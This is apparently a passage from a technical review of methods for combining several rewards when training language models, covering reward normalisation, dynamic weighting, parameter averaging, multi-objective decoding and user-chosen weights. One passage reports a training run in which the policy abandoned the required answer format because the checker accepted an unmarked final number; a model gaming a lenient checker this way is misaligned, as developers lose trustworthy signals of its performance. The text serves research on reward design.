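WAS-PO divides A₁ + A₂ by √(1 + ρ) and A₁ − A₂ by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation. When the scores are nearly identical, their difference hardly varies, and dividing by a number close to zero magnifies it. If a is larger than b, the magnified difference counts in favour of the first score and against the second. The second score's multiplier becomes negative when

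ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²)

For weights of 1 and 0.5, the threshold correlation is exactly 0.8, which is why the table shows a zero. Above that correlation, training rewards the policy for doing worse on format. With equal weights, this reversal never happens. Under the covariance reading, which the paper did not test, the second score would reverse at a lower threshold of b/a, or 0.5 in this example.

They observed a reversal in a run on school mathematics problems, with weights of 1 on accuracy and 0.3 on format. The threshold was 0.55 and the correlation began at about 0.98, so the multipliers were 2.94 and −2.01. The average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.13 at step 500, while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Under GDPO, both rewards reached 0.86.

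The policy could abandon the required format with little loss of correctness reward, because the answer checker accepted the last number in a response if it found no properly marked one. The true correlation soon dropped as well, to about 0.41 by step 50. WAS-PO's running estimate lagged, so the reversal continued while the format reward collapsed.

In tool calling with three or four rewards, WAS-PO raised the weighted training reward but did not improve accuracy on new prompts. With three rewards, the training reward was 3.8% higher than under GDPO and was higher in all seven paired runs, but accuracy on new prompts was 0.438 compared with 0.446. With four rewards, the training reward was 3.9% higher, but accuracy was about 0.03 lower in the two runs with recorded scores. With two rewards, the training reward was lower than under GDPO. WAS-PO also normalises scores over the whole batch instead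 of within each group, so the gains may not come from removing correlations at all.

### Correlated scores and dependent preferences

Whether scores are correlated does not determine whether they are safe to add. Statistical independence depends on the responses that a policy happens to produce, and it neither implies nor follows from preferential independence, which depends on what the developer wants from those responses.

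Suppose half the answers in a batch are correct and half are short, and the two scores are statistically independent. Even then, a developer who cares about brevity only in correct answers can't express that preference as a weighted sum of the scores.

Correlated scores, however, can suit a weighted sum. A developer may want every tool call to use the right format, whether or not it calls the right tool, and may be willing to trade one quality for the other at a constant rate. If the model usually gets both right or both wrong, the scores will be highly correlated, but the weighted sum will still reflect the developer's values. In the mathematics run, the correlation between accuracy and format scores fell from about 0.98 to 0.19 over 500 steps while the developers' priorities stayed the same.

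Correlation can still be a sign that two scores measure the same thing. If a developer adds two reward models that both mostly detect politeness, politeness counts twice. The developer can merge them, as Olaleye and colleagues suggest for near-duplicates. But scores can also correlate because they measure separate qualities that good responses tend to share, so someone has to look at what each score detects.

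### Changing the weights during training

Other researchers accept that rewards improve at different speeds and adjust the weights during training. SAW, the method of He and colleagues, weights each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation, its standard deviation in the batch divided by its mean. A pass-or-fail reward that 95% of responses earn has a coefficient of 0.23, and one that 20% earn has a coefficient of 2. If these are the only two rewards, the first gets 10% of the weight and the second gets 90%.

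In a summarisation test with two rewards, SAW raised GDPO's combined score for quality and conciseness from 18.80 to 19.07 out of 20. It lengthened each training step by less than 3%, while a rival method that compares gradients more than doubled the step time. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, tested SAW independently on writing database queries. Adding SAW to GDPO lowered average accuracy from 67.3% to 65.9% in a 3-billion-parameter model but raised it from 71.6% to 72.2% in a 7-billion-parameter model.

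SAW suits programmed rewards better than scores learned from comparisons, which can contain an arbitrary constant. The constant is harmless in an ordinary weighted sum, but SAW divides by the mean, so a larger constant lowers that reward's weight. He et al. acknowledge the problem and suggest shifting or rescaling learned scores first, but the result then depends on how the developer shifts or rescales them.

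Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, base the adjustment on how much room for improvement remains:

adjusted weight = w·(1 − s)^γ

Here, s is the average reward as a fraction of its possible range, and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. With γ = 0.75, a length reward at 95% of its maximum keeps 11% of its weight, and a correctness reward at 50% keeps 59%.

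The adjustment can change whether training encourages a response. For example, a short, wrong answer might have an advantage of +1 on length and −0.6 on correctness. With equal weights, its total is +0.4, so training makes the answer more likely. After the adjustment, the total is about −0.25, so training makes it less likely. The largest gain over GDPO in the main tests was 9.2 points, on a set of competition problems. The model then solved 37.5% of them, with answers about 40% longer.

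Both methods reduce a reward's weight when the policy already earns it, even if that reward is important. If 99% of responses passed a safety check, the formula with γ = 0.75 would cut that check's weight to about 3% of its original value, although the developer might care most about the remaining 1%. The weight would recover if failures became common again, reaching 30% once a fifth of responses failed. Safe RLHF also adjusts a weight during training, but it moves the policy towards a limit the developer has stated, whereas SAW and the room-for-improvement formula have no such target. Developers can multiply the weights by factors that reflect their own priorities, but the rewards' relative weights still shift with the policy's progress.

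### Leaving out conflicting responses

GD²PO, from Liu, Liu and colleagues, keeps the weights fixed and drops some of the responses. Under its strict rule, a response does not contribute to the update if it scores above the group's average on one reward and below it on another. A softer rule measures how much of the signal survives when the advantages are added:

|Σ wₖ·Aₖ| / Σ |wₖ·Aₖ|

The short, wrong answer above scores 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25 with equal weights, so a threshold of 0.5 would exclude it. Prompts with many excluded responses also get a smaller update.

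In a test that combined helpfulness and harmlessness, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 5.70 under the strict rule, compared with 5.60 under GDPO, and scored slightly higher on both qualities. A substantial share of responses conflicted throughout this training, whereas in tool calling the conflicts were often concentrated in the early steps.

When two qualities conflict persistently, the strict rule often excludes the responses from which the policy could learn to trade one for the other. For example, a group might contain one of each response to the borderline request, with helpfulness and safety scores of (3, −2) for the full answer, (0.7, −0.1) for the partial answer and (−1, 2) for the refusal. Average helpfulness is 0.9 and average safety is about −0.03. The rule excludes the full answer and the refusal because each is above average on one score and below average on the other.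 It keeps only the partial answer, which is slightly below average on both, so training makes that answer less likely. A better compromise at (1.2, 0.2) would be above average on both scores and would become more likely.

The weights also do not affect which responses the strict rule keeps, because a positive weight never changes the sign of an advantage. They affect only the size of the update from those responses. A developer who would accept less helpfulness to get more safety therefore loses much of the control the weights were supposed to provide.

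Wang, Chen and colleagues compared these methods on one task. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to give correct, brief answers, then averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks, allowing at most 4,096 tokens per response.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
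| GD²PO | 39.5% | 478 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| Weights based on room for improvement | 49.9% | 856 |

All the trained models wrote much shorter answers than the starting model, but only one was more accurate. The two methods that adjust the weights produced longer and more accurate answers than GDPO, and a lower fixed weight on length might have had a similar effect on GDPO. Longer answers alone do not explain the difference in accuracy, since GRPO's answers were almost as long and far less accurate. The gap between the last two rows is uncertain, because accuracy varied by about two points between training runs. GD²PO did worse than GDPO here, unlike in its developers' own experiments, so leaving out conflicting responses does not reliably improve results.

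### Crediting each reward to its own tokens

All of these methods give every token of a response the same advantage. If a database query has the right format but uses "at least 30" where the question asked for "more than 30", the penalty for the wrong result applies to the format tags as well as to the mistake. Wu and colleagues avoided this in 2023 by scoring sentences and sub-sentences separately, which required people to mark the errors.

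Zhai and colleagues find the relevant tokens automatically. For each reward, they compute the model's probability for each token in its response twice, with and without the information used to check the response, such as the correct query or an error message from the database. Tokens whose probabilities change most get more of that reward's advantage. In their experiments, they distributed half of each advantage this way and spread the other half evenly.

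With three rewards, one each for format, a query that runs and a correct result, the method raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 71.6% under GDPO to 73.2%. Shuffling the token weights within each response lowered accuracy to 71.0%, so the gain depended on assigning credit to the right tokens. Each training step took 10% to 20% longer.

The method does not change the balance between rewards within a response, because the token weights for each reward average one. Zhai and colleagues report that it helps more when there are more rewards, citing gains of 2.4 and 3.2 points on one instruction-following benchmark where training prompts carried 5 to 13 rewards each. But averaged over all their instruction-following measures, the gains were 1.2 and 0.7 points, smaller than those for database queries with three rewards. The method also needs information for checking the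 response, and that information must change the model's predictions. A length limit does not provide this, so a reward for brevity would still be spread evenly over the response.

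## Averaging models trained on different rewards

Even when each reward has its own tokens, one policy still has to learn from all the rewards at once. Developers can instead train a separate policy on each reward and combine the policies afterwards. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) combined them by averaging their parameters, a form of parameter interpolation.

### Rewarded soups

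Each expert is a copy of the same pretrained model, fine-tuned on one reward. The averaged network has the parameters

θ = λ₁·θ₁ + λ₂·θ₂ + …

The coefficients λ are nonnegative and sum to one. The averaged network is the same size as one expert, so running it takes no more compute. With two rewards, two training runs produce a range of policies. The developers try several sets of coefficients on sample prompts and keep the set that best suits the user.

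Two working networks do not always have a working average, so Rame and colleagues state what they are relying on as two working hypotheses:

- **Linear mode connectivity:** On every reward, the averaged network scores at least as high as the same average of the experts' scores. If one expert scores 3 on helpfulness and the other scores −1, their equal average must score at least 1.
- **Pareto optimality:** As the coefficients vary, the averaged networks cover the whole Pareto front.

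From the second hypothesis, they prove that if a user's own reward is a weighted sum of the trained rewards, with no negative weights, then some average of the experts is the best attainable policy for that user. The user's best policy must be on the Pareto front, because a policy that improved on it for every reward would also have a higher weighted sum. Under the hypothesis, the averages cover the front, so one of them matches the user's best policy.

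The lemma does not cover a user who multiplies the helpfulness of each response by its safety, because the Pareto front shows only the average of each score. This user can still test the averaged networks and pick the best one, but there may be a better policy that is not among them.

To test the hypotheses, Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to write one-sentence summaries. One reward model scored how complete a summary was and the other how faithful it was to the source. They compared averages of two models, each trained on one reward, with models trained separately on weighted sums of both rewards. They measured the area between each set of results and an ideal point, with a smaller area being better.

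| Texts summarised | Averaged experts | Weighted-sum models |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

The averages' area was 8% larger on news and 1% smaller on Reddit, so two training runs came close to matching a whole series of them. The averages also beat the straight line between the experts on both datasets, as the first hypothesis requires. The second hypothesis is harder to test because nobody knows the true Pareto front, and models trained on weighted sums may fall short of it too.

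An averaged network is a new policy, and its responses need not resemble a blend of the experts' responses. For example, one news story was about mobs in Malawi who attacked suspected vampires. The faithfulness expert's summary said only that "vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death", while the completeness expert's summary described the suspected vampires and the no-go zones that followed. Summaries from some of the averaged networks included a detail found in neither expert's summary, that the mobs had killed nine people.

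The method worked less well when the rewards opposed each other. In image captioning, training on the METEOR metric made the other scores worse, and a weighted sum that included METEOR beat averaging. In image generation, results worsened when Rame and colleagues added an explicit-content reward that tended to fall as image quality rose. They expect less favourable results when rewards are fully opposed. This is a concern for helpfulness and harmlessness, which are almost fully opposed on dangerous requests.

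### Why averaging parameters is not averaging rewards

Suppose a policy has a single parameter θ, and its log-odds of giving a polite reply over a rude one are 3θ². Networks with θ = 1 and θ = −1 both reply politely 95% of the time. Averaging their parameters gives θ = 0, and the resulting network replies politely only 50% of the time, so it loses the preference for politeness that the two networks share. If both rewards favoured politeness, training on the average of the rewards would have preserved that preference.

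Real networks have similar symmetries. The attention layers of a language model multiply two sets of numbers, called queries and keys, so reversing the sign of both leaves the output unchanged. Shi and colleagues used this fact in an experiment with two T5-large models, which they trained on the relevance and factuality rewards of Wu and colleagues. At first, averaging the models' parameters worked about as well as mixing their predictions. They then reversed the signs of the queries and keys in the last two layers of one model. This did not change that model's answers, but averaging the two models' parameters now gave noticeably worse results.

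A shared start makes such failures less likely because pretraining has already selected one of the equivalent solutions. If both copies of the toy policy start at θ = 0.5, training for politeness raises θ in both. They might finish at 0.9 and 1.1, and their average of 1.0 would still reply politely 95% of the time. Starting both at exactly zero would not help, because nothing would push them in the same direction. Long training could also move the copies too far apart for averaging to work, but averaging still worked when Rame and colleagues doubled the number of training steps for news summaries and captions.

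Even when an average works, the best coefficients usually differ from the reward weights. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two parameters, x and y:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²
r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The first expert is at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). The table shows what different choices earn when the two rewards have equal weights.

| Choice of parameters | x, y | Weighted reward |
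|---|---|---|
| Average with coefficients 0.5 and 0.5 | 2, 0 | −3.50 |
| Best average (0.29 and 0.71) | 2.43, −0.43 | −2.86 |
| Best parameters overall | 2, −0.6 | −2.60 |

Along x, both rewards fall equally fast on either side of their peaks, so the best value is halfway between the experts. Along y, the second reward falls four times as fast as the first, so the best value is four-fifths of the way to the second expert, and no single coefficient gives both values.

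Rame and colleagues prove that, for rewards of this shape, each expert's ideal share of a parameter is proportional to its reward weight times the curvature of its reward. They also bound the reward lost by using a single coefficient for all parameters. If each expert scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other, their equal average scores 0.75 on the equally weighted sum. The best network could score at most 0.78 if the curvatures differ by at most a factor of two, and at most 0.92 if they differ by up to a factor of ten.

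### The exact mixture for a weighted sum

Combining the experts' probabilities avoids these problems. By the closed-form optimum for a KL penalty, a fully trained expert is πᵢ = π₀·exp(rᵢ/β)/Zᵢ, so exp(rᵢ/β) is proportional to πᵢ/π₀. Substituting this into the optimum for a weighted sum gives

π* ∝ π₀·exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β)
 ∝ π₀·(π₁/π₀)^w₁·(π₂/π₀)^w₂
 = π₁^w₁·π₂^w₂

The factors Zᵢ drop out because they are the same for every response to a prompt, and π₀ cancels because the reward weights add up to one. The exact policy for a weighted sum of rewards is therefore a weighted geometric mixture of the single-reward policies.

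The table applies this to the borderline request, with β = 1, equal reward weights and a starting model that gives each response a third of the time.

| Policy | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness expert | 89% | 9% | 2% |
| Safety expert | 2% | 11% | 88% |
| One of the experts, chosen by coin toss | 46% | 10% | 45% |
| Geometric mixture | 35% | 29% | 35% |

The partial answer is much more likely under the geometric mixture than under the coin toss, because neither expert gives it an extremely low probability. The mixture's percentages match those of a policy trained directly on the equally weighted sum, so it also trades the rewards off at the same rate for every prompt.

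The problem of units also remains. If each expert had its own KL penalty coefficient βᵢ, the mixture would be the best policy for the sum of wᵢ·rᵢ/βᵢ, so an expert trained with half the penalty would count twice as much. Developers usually stop training before the optimum, so the actual balance between rewards also depends on how far each expert has moved from the starting model.

Without a KL penalty, the experts may not contain enough information to find the right policy. The helpfulness expert would always answer in full, and the safety expert would always refuse. At equal weights, the partial answer would have the highest total if it scored (1.2, 0.2), but not if it scored (0.7, −0.1). Each expert would be the same in either case, so no method of combining them could determine which policy is best. Shi and colleagues prove that without a KL penalty or a similar one, every method that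 relies only on the experts, the starting model and the reward weights can fail in this way.

### Multi-objective decoding

Shi and colleagues' method, multi-objective decoding, applies the geometric mixture during text generation. At each step, every expert assigns a probability to each possible next token. The method raises each probability to the power of that expert's reward weight, multiplies the results for each token across experts, and picks the token with the highest product. This amounts to averaging the experts' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities.

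Because the method uses only the experts' outputs, reversing the signs inside one of them has no effect. The experts can even differ in size if they divide text into the same tokens. However, the system has to keep all the experts in memory and run each one for every token.

The formula is exact when applied to whole responses but approximate when applied one token at a time. Suppose two experts each begin with "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time. They agree completely on what follows "Yes", but "No" has two possible continuations, and one expert chooses the first 90% of the time while the other chooses it 10%. In the exact mixture, 62.5% of responses begin with "Yes", because the experts' disagreement after "No" makes those responses less likely. Mixing only the first-token probabilities gives 50%.

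Shi and colleagues also prove that parameter averaging can fail under a KL penalty, whatever the coefficients. Their example has three possible responses, each with its own reward, and a two-layer network. Averaging multiplies both layers of expert i by λᵢ, so the averaged network's logit for response i is λᵢ². With reward weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 and β = 1, the best policy has logits of t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3 for some t. The coefficients would have to be the square roots of these logits. Those square roots add up to at least 1.39, but the coefficients must add up to one.

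The theorem refutes the Pareto hypothesis as a general rule, but it doesn't show that averaging does badly in practice. In this example, the policy averaged with the reward weights as coefficients gives the third response 42% of the time, compared with 45% for the best policy. Averaging can also be exact when the experts differ only in a final linear layer, because averaging their parameters is then the same as averaging their logits.

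The best-known result for multi-objective decoding is a 12.8% gain over parameter averaging on three objectives (helpfulness, harmlessness and humour). The test used Llama-2-7B, with a separate expert for each objective and equal reward weights.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter averaging | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

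The percentage means little, because these scores have no natural zero. Adding one point to every score would leave both policies unchanged but reduce the gain to 3.6%. Multi-objective decoding was also much less helpful here. It had the higher weighted score for seven of the ten mixed sets of weights that Shi and colleagues tried. Parameter averaging scored higher for the other three, all of which gave helpfulness a weight of at least 0.4. In a separate test that balanced harmlessness against humour, a model retrained on the weighted sum beat multi-objective decoding.

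Shi and colleagues also combined three models, one specialised in coding, one in safety and one in general quality. The models had different training histories, so the derivation does not strictly hold for them. With roughly equal weights, the mixture solved 22% of the problems in a coding test, fewer than any of the three models alone. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, it solved 45%, more than any of them. A developer could not have predicted these results from the weights alone.

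The method also accepts negative weights. In a test with Alpaca-7B, weights of 5 on a helpfulness expert and −4 on a harmlessness expert produced enthusiastic advice on burning down a house. The harmlessness score was −14.88, compared with −8.26 for the helpfulness expert alone. Parameter averaging with the same weights produced only a single repeated word. A developer who lets people set the weights therefore has to restrict their range, since a negative weight on a harmlessness expert makes the output more harmful.

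### Training on mixed rewards before averaging

Bone Soup, a method by Xie and colleagues, also averages parameters, but it trains each model on a weighted sum of the rewards in which one dominates. For two rewards, one model might use weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other 0.4 and 0.6. In their two-parameter example, these models have parameters (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Averaging them equally gives (2, −0.58), which earns −2.60, the same as the best parameters earn to two decimal places.

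Bone Soup chooses the averaging coefficients so that the models' reward weights, averaged with the same coefficients, match the user's. Suppose one model was trained with reward weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the other with 0.4 and 0.6. A user who wants weights of 0.5 and 0.5 gets equal coefficients. For weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the coefficients are 2 and −1, which extrapolates past the first model, away from the second. Any request with a first weight outside the range 0.4 to 0.6 needs such extrapolation, which the two hypotheses behind rewarded soups do not cover.

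Xie and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-2-7B. They measured the area covered by each method's results, so here a larger number is better.

| Rewards | Rewarded soups | Multi-objective decoding | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness and humour | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Faithfulness and human preference (summaries) | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |

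Some of the gain may come from another step, in which Bone Soup moves the averaged model 10% to 50% further from the starting model. Xie and colleagues found that this step improved the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. They evaluated the models with reward models and GPT-4, with no human judges.

In their question-answering experiments, a model trained only on factuality drifted quickly from its starting point, which triggered an early stop. A model trained mainly on factuality, with some weight on the other rewards, was more stable and ended with a higher factuality score. Training on a single reward therefore does not always produce the best model for that reward.

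*Merge and Guide* treats rewarded soups as the special case of Bone Soup in which each model is trained on only one reward, and argues that Bone Soup's averaged model earns a higher weighted reward. Both methods approximate the policy that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of rewards, so a better approximation more closely matches the behavior that the sum favors, including behavior a developer might reject.

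### Mixing policies during training

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from Bone Soup. They argue that conflicting rewards compete within each update and produce a policy that does poorly on all of them. Their method, PRISM, trains one positive policy for each reward and one negative policy that learns to produce failures of any kind. To choose the next token, it combines their logits:

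combined logit = α₁·z₁ + α₂·z₂ + … − γ·z₋

Here zₖ is the logit from the positive policy for reward k, z₋ is the logit from the negative policy, and the weights α sum to 1 + γ. By the same derivation as before, this mixture is the best policy for a weighted sum of the rewards minus γ times a penalty that is large whenever any one reward is low.

PRISM's penalty lets the trade-off rate between rewards vary. In training, PRISM applies a sigmoid to each reward's advantage and takes the geometric mean of the results. With two rewards, a response that is average on both gets 0.50, and one with advantages of +1.5 and −1.5 gets 0.39. A plain sum would score the two responses equally, but PRISM penalises the second more. The effect depends on γ, which was only 0.05 in a test of adjustable weights, so the weighted sum still had most of the influence there.

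PRISM runs all its policies on one shared network, with a different learned prefix for each. Every positive policy updates the shared parameters, so the rewards still compete to some extent. Computing and memory needs also grow with the number of policies.

In tests on science questions, PRISM's overall score was 17.8 points above the best rival for a small DeepSeek model, but much of that lead came from format. On the graduate-level GPQA questions, the PRISM model used the required format 81% of the time, compared with 26% for GDPO, while its accuracy was 33%, compared with 28%. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the reported lead was 8.0 points, but one of the averages used to calculate it is given as 58.45 when its three components average 47.62. Correcting this reduces the lead to 2.6 points. For a larger Qwen model, the lead was 0.6 points.

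PRISM also scored higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness in three sets of prompts. On the first, it averaged 3.41, compared with 3.26 for the next-best method, and its leads on the others were smaller. In tool calling, removing the negative policy lowered accuracy by 0.6 or 1.5 points, depending on the measure. Liang, Zhong and colleagues compared PRISM with sums and products of rewards and with GDPO, but not with rewarded soups or multi-objective decoding, so the results do not show whether it mixes policies better than those earlier methods.

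*SMOPD* (2026) merges specialised policies, each of which prioritises one reward, by training a single policy to imitate them (distillation). In a test with conflicting rewards on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, two specialised policies scored 5.500 and 5.522, barely above GDPO's 5.498, while the merged policy scored 5.646.

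## Letting users choose the weights

Wu and colleagues had to retrain their question-answering model for every relevance weight they tried. With rewarded soups or multi-objective decoding, developers can choose the weights after training or let users choose them.

The argument for letting users choose the weights is that people want different things from the same answer. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, give the example of three users, two of whom prefer one response while the third prefers a more concise one. A single reward model trained on all three users' preferences learns the majority's preference and mispredicts the third user's.

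Real ratings suggest that such differences are large. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated responses from 21 language models. Longer responses to the same prompt got higher ratings on average, but people varied widely in how much weight they gave to length. If these weights follow a bell curve, about one participant in eleven preferred the shorter of two otherwise similar responses.

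Even when users set the weights, the developer still chooses which qualities users can adjust, which reward models measure those qualities, and how far each weight can move.

### Personalized Soups

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, offered three choices, each between two opposed preferences:

- expertise: an answer that an elementary school student could follow, or one that only a PhD student in the field could
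- informativeness: a concise answer, or one with all the background
- style: friendly and funny, or unfriendly

Picking one preference from each of the three pairs gives eight combinations. Jang and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of human annotators to compare responses on one preference at a time. They then trained six copies of Tulu-7B, an instruction-following model, each on one preference. When a user asks for a combination, the system averages the parameters of the three matching copies. The user can switch preferences on or off but cannot set how much conciseness to give up for friendliness.

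An alternative was a single policy trained on all eight combinations of preferences, with the three chosen preferences written into the prompt. Its reward was the unweighted average of three scores. The table gives each method's average win rate against the other five, excluding ties.

| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Merged models (Personalized Soups) | 55.23% | 55.29% |
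| Preferences in the prompt, reinforcement learning | 52.49% | 58.70% |
| Preferences in the prompt, imitation of good answers | 52.99% | 52.20% |
| Preferences in the prompt, no further training | 51.68% | 44.74% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.57% | 46.71% |
| Starting model | 44.04% | 42.36% |

GPT-4 ranked the merged models first, but people ranked the prompted policy first. When people compared these two directly, they preferred the prompted policy 86 times and the merged models 67 times, with 87 ties. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in seven. Some of the published human win rates don't match the counts in the paper's appendix. Averages recomputed from those counts are 57.2% for the prompted policy and 54.2% for the merged models, so the order stays the same.

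Merging makes it easier to add preferences. When Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic styles, the number of combinations rose to 16. They trained two more models for merging but had to retrain the prompted policy on all 16 combinations. With GPT-4 as the judge, the merged models won 59.06% of comparisons, excluding ties.

Changing the style could also change an answer's factual claims. When asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, the merged model for simple, concise and friendly answers said it is a fruit. The one for simple, concise and sassy answers said it is neither, and the one for expert, detailed and unfriendly answers said it is a herb rather than a fruit. None of the six rewards measured accuracy, so users could not choose a weight for it.

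### An evaluation that assumes additivity

Jang and colleagues had judges compare two responses on each of the three dimensions to decide which suited a user better. A win counted as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, and the response with a positive total won. Two narrow wins therefore outweigh one heavy loss, even for a user who cares mostly about the dimension where the response lost.

This procedure is cruder than a weighted sum of scores, because it adds only the directions of the differences and ignores their sizes. It can even go round in a circle. Suppose three responses rank as follows, with 1 the best:

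| Response | Expertise | Informativeness | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Response A beats B on two of three dimensions, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. A weighted sum gives each response a single total, so it cannot produce this cycle.

Jang and colleagues assumed that the dimensions were additive and equally weighted, both in this evaluation and in the prompted policy's reward. But a user might enjoy jokes in a simple explanation and find them distracting in an expert one, which would violate preferential independence. They could have tested whether preferences add up by asking judges which response best suited a user with all three preferences, then checking whether the separate verdicts predicted the answer.

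They found that, when adding scores for the prompted policy, a single reward model that read each preference in turn worked better than several separate reward models. They suspect that the separate models' scores were hard to normalise, which is the problem of the missing shared unit. A single model doesn't guarantee a shared unit either, but its scores all come from the same output layer, so they are more likely to have similar ranges.

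### Other ways to apply a user's weights

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, put target scores in the prompt instead of weights. They scored each response in the training data with every reward model, added the scores to the prompt and fine-tuned Llama-2 7B to reproduce the response. The model learns what responses with given scores look like, so the system can later put the desired scores in the prompt. Few training responses scored highly on both rewards, so they also had the model write responses for high target scores and trained it on the better ones.

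The system then has to convert a user's weights into targets. A linear conversion sets both targets to the middle of their ranges when two weights are equal, even though the user cares about both qualities. By default, Yang and colleagues set the target to the maximum for any reward whose weight is at least 1/N, where N is the number of rewards, and lower it in proportion for smaller weights. The table shows both conversions for two rewards, as percentages of each reward's range.

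| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Straight-line targets | Default targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 50%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 70%, 30% | 100%, 60% |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 90%, 10% | 100%, 20% |

The default worked better in the tests. However, when a user raises the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.7, the system only lowers the harmlessness target and leaves the helpfulness target unchanged.

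Rewards-in-Context gave better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than rewarded soups or policies trained on weighted sums of rewards. It took 153 GPU hours, compared with 623 for rewarded soups and 1,477 for five weighted-sum policies, or about 295 per policy.

A user can also ask for scores that no response could reach. Wang and colleagues give the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. Their method, Directional Preference Alignment, avoids this by putting a direction in the prompt instead of a target. The direction is a list of weights whose squares add up to 1, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity. With these weights, an extra point of verbosity cancels 0.75 points of helpfulness. Some response always has the highest weighted total, so the prompt never asks for something impossible.

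To teach a model to follow directions, Wang and colleagues sampled five directions for each prompt and had the model write 16 responses for each. They kept the response with the highest weighted sum, fine-tuned on the results and repeated the process. By their own reward model's scores, the resulting version of Mistral-7B combined helpfulness and brevity better than a version trained with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, it was only competitive with the DPO model. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo and their reward model have different preferences. If so, the user's weights apply to qualities that another judge would score differently.

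Weights can go in the prompt as ordinary text. One of the training methods in *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) lists each objective in plain words with a weight to two decimal places, then tells the model to maximise its weighted score. But a model may ignore a number in its prompt. Conditional Language Policy, a 2024 method, instead feeds the reward weights into the network's attention layers, so they alter the computation directly. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as steerable and needing few extra parameters, and adapts this kind of conditioning to let users vary how much risk a model takes.

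Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *DeAL*, apply the weights while the model is writing. At each step, their system takes the most probable next tokens, extends each into a short continuation and picks the token with the highest value of

log P(text so far) + λ · (w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂)

Here the rewards score the text together with its continuation, and λ sets how strongly they count relative to the model's own probabilities. The language model needs no retraining, but writing the extra continuations makes the system slower. Huang and colleagues tested five settings on MPT-7B-instruct. The table shows the share of responses that people labelled harmless or helpful.

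| Weights (harmlessness, helpfulness) | Harmless, malicious prompts | Helpful, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 100% | 23% |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 100% | 34% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 77% | 48% |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 43% | 67% |
| 0, 1 | 20% | 77% |

The paper prints the fourth pair of weights as 0.25 and 0.50, probably by mistake. Users could choose the balance between harmlessness and helpfulness, but none of the five settings did as well as a single reward model trained on both kinds of comparison, which led to 100% harmless and 67% helpful responses. That model can learn to score a dangerous request differently from an ordinary one, while the weighted sum uses the same weights for both.

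### Whether people can state a weight

Before chatting with any model, the PRISM participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity from 0 to 100. Most participants rated most of the qualities as important, with averages of 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factuality and 81 for safety. These ratings are not trade-off rates, because someone who gives helpfulness 90 and safety 80 has not said how much safety they would give up for a more helpful answer. They also couldn't know how much more helpful or safe an answer is when its score from the corresponding reward model rises by one point.

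Chen and colleagues compared the importance ratings with what the same people rewarded in nearly 30,000 responses. They built a simple text measure for each quality, such as a count of cautionary phrases for safety. Participants who rated a quality as more important gave its text measure only 0.09 points more weight on average, on a 100-point rating scale, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.25. However, they gave higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality. People's stated priorities are therefore related to how they rate models, but a control labelled "safety" will reflect those priorities only if its reward model measures what people perceive as safety.

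Specific requests were more informative about length, which the survey had not asked about. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Adding such requests to a model that predicted people's choices raised its accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while adding the importance ratings in the same way lowered it by 0.23. Both effects are much smaller than the 1.11 points gained from a better prediction model that used no personal information. The median participant had six conversations, which provided little data for learning an individual's weights.

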